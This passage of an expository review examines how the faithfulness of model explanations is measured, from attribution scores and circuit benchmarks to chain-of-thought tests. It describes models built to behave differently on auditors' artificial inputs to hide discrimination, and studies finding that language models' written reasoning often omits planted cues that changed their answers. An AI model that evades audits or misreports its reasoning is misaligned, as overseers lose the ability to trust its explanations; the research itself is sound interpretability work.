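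If the filter had required both words, the results would be reversed. The output would be 0 whether we kept only "prize" or deleted it, so both measures would equal 1, which is the worst result for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness.

Both measures are correct. The word "prize" was enough for the first filter to output 1, but the output didn't depend on it. The one-word explanation could be read as saying either that "prize" was enough or that the output depended on it.

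An explanation that names both words gets perfect scores on both measures. But so does one that lists every word in the email, so evaluators have to limit the explanation's length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over explanations of different lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. If the limit is one word, no explanation of this email can score above 0 on comprehensiveness.

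Infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator tries. Suppose we delete one word at a time. Neither deletion affects the output, so scores of 0 for both words have an infidelity of 0, the best possible, even though the filter looks only at those words. Scores of ½ and ½, the Shapley values when the baseline is an empty email, have an infidelity of ¼. Now suppose we also delete both words together and weight the three changes equally. The scores of 0 and 0 then have an infidelity of ⅓ and the scores of ½ and ½ have ⅙, so the ranking reverses even though the filter, the email and the formula are the same.

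Deleting words, like intervention, can create unrealistic inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing real inputs. One of its measures is also called sufficiency, but is defined differently. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", sufficiency here is the probability that another photograph with a zebra gets the same label. This probability depends on which photographs the model is given, so an explanation can be more faithful for one set of photographs than for another.

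Their other measure, consistency, is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same output. They prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, because its scores always add up to the output minus a constant. But this holds however SHAP divides the credit among the features, so consistency can't help anyone choose between intervention and conditioning. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that verification is impossible for some explanation systems. Roughly, if every input gets a unique explanation, there are no matching cases to compare.

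### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank explanations in the opposite order to the others. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent, that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing only one feature lowers the score by 12 for feature 1, 3 for feature 2, 2 for feature 3 and 1 for feature 4. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

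They compare three explanations of the same output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features that each explanation scores highest.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

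Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two.

The example shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. It depends on features that interact strongly. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the contributions of the kept and deleted features always add up to the same total, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness must rank explanations identically. But large neural networks have plenty of interactions, and Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies that found the measures disagreeing in practice. One of these studies concluded that some of the measures weren't reliable enough to use in real scenarios.

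To find out where the measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them in a common form with three parts:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the evaluator runs through the model.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the evaluator combines the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, between the model's score on the full input and its score on the input without R, and counts a fall as favourable. A popular measure for heat maps also counts falls as favourable but makes many comparisons. It scrambles the highest-ranked region of the image, then the top two regions, and so on, and averages the falls.

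Shanklin and colleagues then consider why the measures disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second account fits best and call faithfulness an "incompletely specified relation" between an explanation and a model. On this view, an evaluator should decide what the explanation is supposed to claim and pick a measure that tests that claim, rather than look for the most accurate of the eight measures.

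The spam filter supports them, since the two measures tested different claims and gave the correct result for each. Their case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker, because their scheme includes only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Suppose two programs add numbers, one by calculating and the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. They give the same output for every input, so these measures can't distinguish them. But "it carried the one" could be true only of the first program. Anyone who wants an explanation to describe the steps inside a model has a different idea of faithfulness, which none of the eight measures can test. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to explanations that score or select features.

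Jacovi and Goldberg had found a similar assumption behind many earlier tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe the assumption without defending it. Researchers have used it to criticise explanations based on attention, the weights with which a language model draws on different words. They trained models that imitated another model's predictions but had different attention weights. But if the imitations worked differently inside, their explanations should have differed too.

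### Why the bank said no

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a 2026 revision of the regulation left it in place. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The notice doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the lender may choose among methods of selecting reasons.

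Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the rejected applicant with the profile of an approved one. It then uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

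The law's purpose helps decide which approved profile to use. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants where they fell short. If the bank compares an applicant with somebody who has an outstanding record, the notice may list a weakness that many successful applicants share. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the borderline for approval, and one of the regulation's examples supports this choice. The Wells Fargo method permits such a profile, though its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

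The law doesn't settle what to do when factors work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, so the history and the balances get 2 each. If the notice has room for two reasons, it will name the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting the balances alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the high balances were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them.

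Ranking the factors by their individual effects would put the history and the balances first, with 4 points each. This isn't obviously better, because fixing both still saves only 4 points. Applying sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the same numbers, with the approved profile's values in place of deleted factors, gives the following results:

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
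|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent applications | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high balances | 5.5 | 4 |
| High balances and missed payments | 6.5 | 7 |

The notice that the Shapley method would produce scores best on sufficiency, while one that neither method would produce scores best on comprehensiveness. The second notice would help the applicant most, because acting on it would take 7 points off her score.

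Comprehensiveness can undervalue a useful notice, even when the purpose is to help people qualify. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, as the spam filter did with its two words, and both are bad. A notice that names only one of the factors scores 0 on comprehensiveness, although the penalty is real and the applicant needs to know about it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat joint effects, but they want evaluators to state and justify their choices. Otherwise a lender could try several measures and report whichever one its notices passed.

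### Scrambling the weights

Some tests of faithfulness don't require knowing the right explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. They then compared the saliency maps from before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

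Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces detailed maps, gave nearly the same picture after the group randomised many of the layers. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, and people presumably found them convincing because they showed the outline of the right object.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, though not quite conclusive for every image. If a picture is black except in the centre, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the centre. Some methods also multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. A black pixel with a value of 0 then gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the picture's outline can remain visible in the map even if the other scores change completely. Comparing the maps by eye is therefore risky.

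Passing proves very little. A program could use a network's weights only to seed a random number generator and then draw random dots. Its map would change completely with the weights, so it would pass without explaining anything. Both versions of SHAP would usually pass too, since their scores also depend on the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect any simplified explanation to have counterexamples, so they would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of similar inputs. This requires a test that scores a method, in addition to one that can reject it.

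### Using real cases as the test

Rawal and colleagues propose a score of this kind, called AXE, which needs neither ideal explanations nor altered inputs. Suppose a model rates a pneumonia patient as high risk, and an explanation names age and asthma as the two most important features. AXE finds the real patients most similar to this one, using only age and asthma to compare them. It then predicts that the model gave this patient the output it gave most of those neighbours. AXE repeats this for every patient, using the top features from each patient's own explanation, and reports how often its predictions were right. The ground truth is the model's output, so AXE never uses what happened to the patients.

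In one of the paper's examples, four methods gave conflicting explanations of a network's prediction that a person had diabetes. With five neighbours and the top four features, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These differences are less impressive than they look, because a gap of 0.2 can reflect just one of the five neighbours.

A more demanding test involved fairwashing, the use of explanations to hide discrimination. Other researchers had shown how to build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. The tool then ranks a harmless feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten such models from data on credit and crime. The credit models favoured men, and the crime models favoured white people. For each model, they checked whether a measure scored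 explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named a harmless one.

AXE got all ten right. A measure that changes the important features and checks whether the output changes got three wrong, and one that changes the unimportant features and checks whether the output stays the same got seven wrong. For one credit model, AXE scored the true explanations 1.00 and the false ones 0.68, while the measure that changes the important features scored them 0.032 and 0.148.

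The other measures failed because they also run the model on artificial inputs, and these models don't discriminate on those inputs. Rawal and colleagues make a more general mathematical argument. For any measure that scores explanations on artificial inputs near a case, one can define an explanation method that gets the best possible score by choosing the explanation that optimises the measure. LIME and SHAP are methods of this kind for particular choices of inputs. So a high score may show only that the explanation and the measure rely on similar artificial inputs.

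AXE has a different weakness, because a feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that always have the same value, an explanation that names the unused one would get a perfect score, because people who match on one feature also match on the other. AXE is therefore closer to conditioning than to intervention. It would also rate the date in the bank's model, a suppressor variable, as no better than guessing. The fairwashing test didn't expose this weakness because the harmless features, which scored between 0.68 and 0.77, evidently weren't close substitutes for the protected ones. So far AXE works only on tabular data and models with two possible outputs.

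A dishonest lender could exploit both weaknesses. Suppose postcode predicts race almost perfectly in the lender's data. The lender builds a model that uses race for real applicants but switches to postcode when it detects an artificial input. The stated reason for each rejection is postcode. AXE would give this explanation a high score, because postcode predicts the model's decisions about real people. A test that altered the postcode would also support it, because the model would detect the altered input and switch to using postcode. Neither measure would reveal that the explanation was false, so an auditor would have to look inside the model to find the switch.

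## What happens when the right answer is built in beforehand?

Suppose the auditor's tools find no switch between race and postcode in the lender's model. Either the model has no switch or the tools missed it. To find out how reliable the tools are, she could test them on models that have deliberately been given a known mechanism. The ground truth is then a fact about the model itself, known before anyone writes an explanation.

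### Models that are sums

The simplest model to build is a sum of separate terms, such as

F = 2x₁ + x₂x₃

If a model computes 2x₁ + x₂x₃, then at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 3 its two terms contribute 2 and 6 to the output of 8. Carmichael and Scheirer used such contributions to check five attribution methods in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023). The formula doesn't settle how to split the 6 between x₂ and x₃, so they compare 6 with the sum of a method's scores for those two features, which means a method that gave all 6 to x₂ and none to x₃ would pass.

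They tested the methods on 2,000 random formulas and on additive models trained on real data. The table gives some of the average errors on real data. An error of 0 means the scores are in the same proportions as the true contributions, and an error of 1 means the two are unrelated. SHAPR is the conditioning software of Aas and colleagues, and MAPLE, like LIME, fits local linear models.

| Data and type of additive model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
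|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Home loans, smooth curves | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Home loans, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's success is less impressive than it looks because, when a model is a sum of terms, Shapley values calculated by intervention are exactly the true contributions minus their averages, and the test adds the averages back. SHAP's remaining errors presumably come from estimating the values from samples. SHAPR scores lower because it shares credit among correlated features, as its designers intended. LIME reports slopes, which the test multiplies by the feature's value, so LIME can get the slope right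 and still fail. For example, if a term is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9, but the slope is 6 and the product is 18.

All five methods did worse as the formulas gained features and interactions. A method's accuracy in predicting the model's output did not reliably indicate its faithfulness, with rank correlations between the two ranging from 0.20 to 1.00. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than the formulas, so a method that fails on the formulas probably won't do better on the networks.

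### Circuits and activation replacement

Attribution scores describe how inputs relate to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps in between, and much of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes their main parts. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Between the attention heads are layers called MLPs, which process each token's list separately. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later,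 a head can find the earlier "Aunt" and copy what came after it, so the model predicts "Sally".

In a well-known case study, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that help the language model GPT-2 small finish sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to". The right answer is "Anna". Researchers can test such a circuit by replacing activations:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its answer.
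2. Run it on another sentence, the donor, and store what every component outputs.
3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite the output of each component outside the circuit with the stored value. Components inside the circuit compute as usual.
4. Check whether the model still prefers "Anna".

Some researchers overwrite the outputs with averages over many sentences, or with zeros, instead of a donor's values. They can also replace a single head to see whether the answer changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a common formula for the result:

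faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right name over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component has donor values. If m is 4 for the whole model, −1 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so we can't check whether circuits that score 0.8 tend to be right.

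### Programs turned into networks

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, got around this by writing the circuit first. Tracr is a compiler, a program that translates other programs, and it produces the weights of a transformer. One of its examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = average of is_x over this token and all earlier ones

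For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. Tracr first lists the program's operations and the values each can take. It then uses hand-designed blocks to turn operations on single tokens into MLPs and operations that combine tokens into attention heads. Finally, it arranges the blocks in layers, gives each variable its own place in the residual stream and writes out the weights. The finished network has 14 numbers per token, one of which holds is_x and another frac_prevs. The whole computation uses one MLP and one attention head.

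These networks involve no training, and they don't look like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out, and a method could do well on them for that reason alone. InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers that keep a known circuit but have more natural weights. For nearly all of them, the group started from a compiled network and assigned each of its components to a component of a new transformer, which also had spare ones. They then trained the new network to meet three requirements at once:

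- It gives the right answers.
- If someone replaces the activations of matching components in both networks with those from another input, both give the same output.
- If someone replaces the activations of a spare component, the output stays the same.

The last requirement was new. Without it, networks met the other two while their spare components still influenced the answer.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true. When they replaced activations with averages, only the circuit's components mattered, but when they used zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered too, though many researchers distrust replacement with zeros anyway. The retraining also fails for many programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt on 30 more, in which 21 of the resulting networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour. A benchmark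 can include only the successful networks, which may come from the easier programs.

InterpBench has still settled at least one question left open by an earlier comparison, which used circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC, a method that prunes connections by replacing activations, found the known circuits more accurately than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. EAP, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did badly, but this may be partly because of the benchmark. The gradients in its networks were unusually small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection.

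### Agents that explain circuits

Finding a circuit doesn't show what each of its components does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to language models that could write and run their own experiments. The study used 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose circuits had 163 components in total. Each agent received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It observed a component, guessed its role, tested the guess by replacing activations and revised it if the test failed. It then chose one of five labels for each component, such as "aggregator", and described in words what the component and the whole network did.

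| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are an easy test, because an agent that always chose the most common label would be right 44% of the time. An agent might also work out the task from the examples without looking inside the network. The component descriptions are the best evidence of understanding, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

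The stronger agents' first guesses usually fitted their observations. The agents more often went wrong later, when they designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or left a guess unresolved. Newer models would probably do better, but would still need a reliable way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Many automatic methods search for circuits with high faithfulness, so a flaw in the score would mislead even a perfect search. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for such a flaw by comparing circuits of equal size, because a smaller circuit might do worse just for being smaller. They measured two things about each circuit:

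- **F, its faithfulness.** On 100 prompts, they compared the circuit's probabilities for each possible answer with the whole model's, using a standard measure called KL divergence. A higher F means the two are closer.
- **Q, its held-out behaviour.** On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model, with donor values for everything outside the circuit. For a task about comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.

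F misranks a pair if it is higher for the circuit with the lower Q.

They first tried this without any search, by swapping some parts for others in published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and in the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks. With donor values, F misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. With zeros, it often misranked far more. On the task about years, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit F ranked higher had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

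They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. EAP-IG is a refinement of EAP, and Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. These are the results with donor values:

| Method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss in Q | Misranked pairs, InterpBench | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
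| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

So choosing by F gave the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from the pretrained models, but the loss was usually small. The group tested each prompt with three donors, so a one-point loss can come from a difference in three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may have been practically tied.

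The circuit with the lower Q may also not be worse. Suppose the model gives "Anna" a probability of 51% and "Tom" 49%. One circuit gives them 95% and 5%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. The first circuit scores better on Q because it gives the same answer as the model, while the second scores much better on F because its probabilities are almost identical to the model's. I would prefer the second too. But this doesn't justify losses of 25 points in Q, which mean that the circuit with the better F gave many more wrong answers.

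Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components take inputs from components outside it, so replacing the outside values changes the conditions in which the circuit works. A circuit may therefore score well on F because it works with the replacement values rather than because it does what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the mistake persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the model's original signals in place of the replacements, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first, on both the prompts used for the search and separate ones. Restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough for 60 pairs.

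The circuits stayed the same throughout, so the replaced signals affected the ranking. But 50 tries is a lot, and a useful control would be to run the same search on pairs F had ranked correctly and see how often it made the ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the original signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so they present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

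Q tests behaviour, not mechanism, as they also acknowledge. In their results, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit of the same size in nine of the ten InterpBench networks. If Q measured how closely a circuit matched the true mechanism, the built-in circuit would almost certainly have scored at least as high.

### One network, many explanations

Perhaps a trained network has no single true mechanism to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each.

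One unit can have several interpretations that each fit all of its activations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count it as "on" above 0.25, and AND if we count it as "on" above 0.75.

The group also started with an algorithm and looked for units that could be carrying it out. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In a perfect match, altering the units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

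Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

Some of this variety comes from allowing only on/off descriptions. "It counts how many inputs are 1" describes the unit above better than either OR or AND. But better descriptions of units wouldn't reduce the number of circuits. The 85 circuits show that being able to do the task alone is a weak requirement, since several parts of a network may each be able to do it. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. The InterpBench networks meet that requirement by design, which probably makes their circuits easier to identify than those of ordinary networks.

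Researchers have found similar ambiguity in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits barely overlap but each preserves nearly all of a model's performance on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different sentence templates lead to different circuits for the task with the two names. How similar two circuits appear also depends on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Circuits from two versions of a model seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

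This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or steer a model, because any explanation that works will do. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. But the lender's auditor wants to rule out the use of race. Even if she finds a circuit that reproduces the lending decisions from income and debts alone, the model may have another that uses race.

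### What a proof adds

Researchers normally check a circuit on samples of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use verification software, which can prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a region. They join the circuit to a copy of the whole network, feed both the same picture and have the software try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount for any change to the picture within set limits. They can also prove that the circuit keeps working with any replacement values that pictures in the region could produce. In their tests on image networks, tiny changes to a picture could break circuits found by sampling.

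This is an improvement because it rules out failures that a sample would miss. It also addresses part of the problem that Geng and colleagues found, since the result no longer depends on a particular donor. But the proof covers only the chosen region, and the experiments used standard vision models from verification research, not large language models.

Nor does a proof single out one circuit. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network has two inputs and six components, which compute

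x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0

The network combines all six components with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂. The first component alone gives the right output for every input. So does any pair made of one copy of x₁ and one copy of x₁ XOR x₂, though neither member of the pair is enough alone. This gives five circuits that are provably faithful and have no unnecessary components. The first component is the smallest of these circuits, but that doesn't make it any more "the" mechanism than the other four, because the network computes all six components.

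### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Circuits made of whole components are often hard to read because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A popular theory, superposition, is that networks hold more internal features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

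x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

It is trained to make x accurate while keeping almost all of the z's at zero. People or language models then look at the texts that make a given z large and name the feature, for example "legal terminology".

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, based on examples, then used the description to judge which words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, its judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. They were little better than guesses when the researchers gave each word new random numbers each time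 it appeared.

The descriptions of the random copies may still have been true. A random network gives a word the same starting numbers each time it appears, so it can contain a direction that responds to "and". Li and colleagues' probes also recovered part of the Othello board from an untrained network, though far less than from the trained one. Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random language models. In the later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random copies' features mostly responded to one word or a few.

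In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. When all the directions were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered 3 of the 3,200. Autoencoders can therefore find the true directions, but reconstructing the activations well doesn't show that they have found them.

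The group also compared ordinary autoencoders on a real language model with versions in which it had set either the directions or the conditions that activate them at random. The random versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90 in an automated test of how well a language model's descriptions fitted the features. In a test of editing the model through its features, the random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. One random version did learn something, because it could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees during training, but another version's directions were fixed.

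*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. It describes this as a minimal check, since it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well.

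### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, reasoning that a method that can't find the circuit in a small network with one task won't be faithful in a large language model. That is mostly right, although EAP's trouble with tiny gradients shows that a method can also fail because of how the test was built. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence about how a method will perform on large models. Geng and colleagues found that, across all four discovery methods, F misranked 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained models and 8.7% in InterpBench. The tasks also differed, so the gap may not be due to size or training, but it gives no reason to think real models are easier.

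An InterpBench network also has only one task, so it can't be used to test whether a circuit is specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested this in ordinary language models. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific but less consistent. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that a circuit discovered on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit discovered on either task alone was not. The apparent circuit for a task may therefore partly reflect which examples the researchers chose.

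Khan and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in a large model. They gave their agents a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. But this was only one circuit, which other people had already found, and the explanations were judged against those people's conclusions.

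The auditor could make the test more like her own problem by training a lending model of realistic size and hiding a switch in it herself. If her tools missed that switch, she would know not to rely on them. But they could find it and still miss the lender's, because he might have hidden his differently.

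## Do language models report their own reasoning correctly?

If the lender used a language model, the auditor could ask the model why it rejected an applicant. It would reply in clear English and perhaps cite her income and debts. The auditor would then need a way to check whether those were the actual reasons.

A language model can explain itself before it answers, by writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), or afterwards, in reply to a question such as "How did you get that?" Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

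A language model produces one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore change the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can only describe, correctly or not, how the model reached it.

In either case, fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Models learn to explain things mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and that training doesn't compare an explanation with the network's own calculations. A model can learn to write a plausible explanation for refusing a loan whether or not it decides on loans that way. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

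### Planting a cue

Most tests of written reasoning follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. If the answer changes to B, conclude that the cue influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

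This gives researchers partial ground truth about the model. They know that the cue made a difference because they changed nothing else, but they don't know how the model otherwise reached its answer. The test can show that a chain of thought omitted the cue. But if the chain of thought mentions the professor and then offers four chemical arguments for B, the test can't confirm the whole explanation, because it doesn't show whether any of those arguments had an effect.

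In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts. For instance, they arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought included it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, Young reports. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

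Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The written cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test, but these rates depend on the test as well as the model. Young's cues were blunter, the judging was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed.

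The choice of judge also matters a great deal. Young's main judge, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method searched for words that pointed to the cue, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to three other models.

| What the cue claimed | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
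|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

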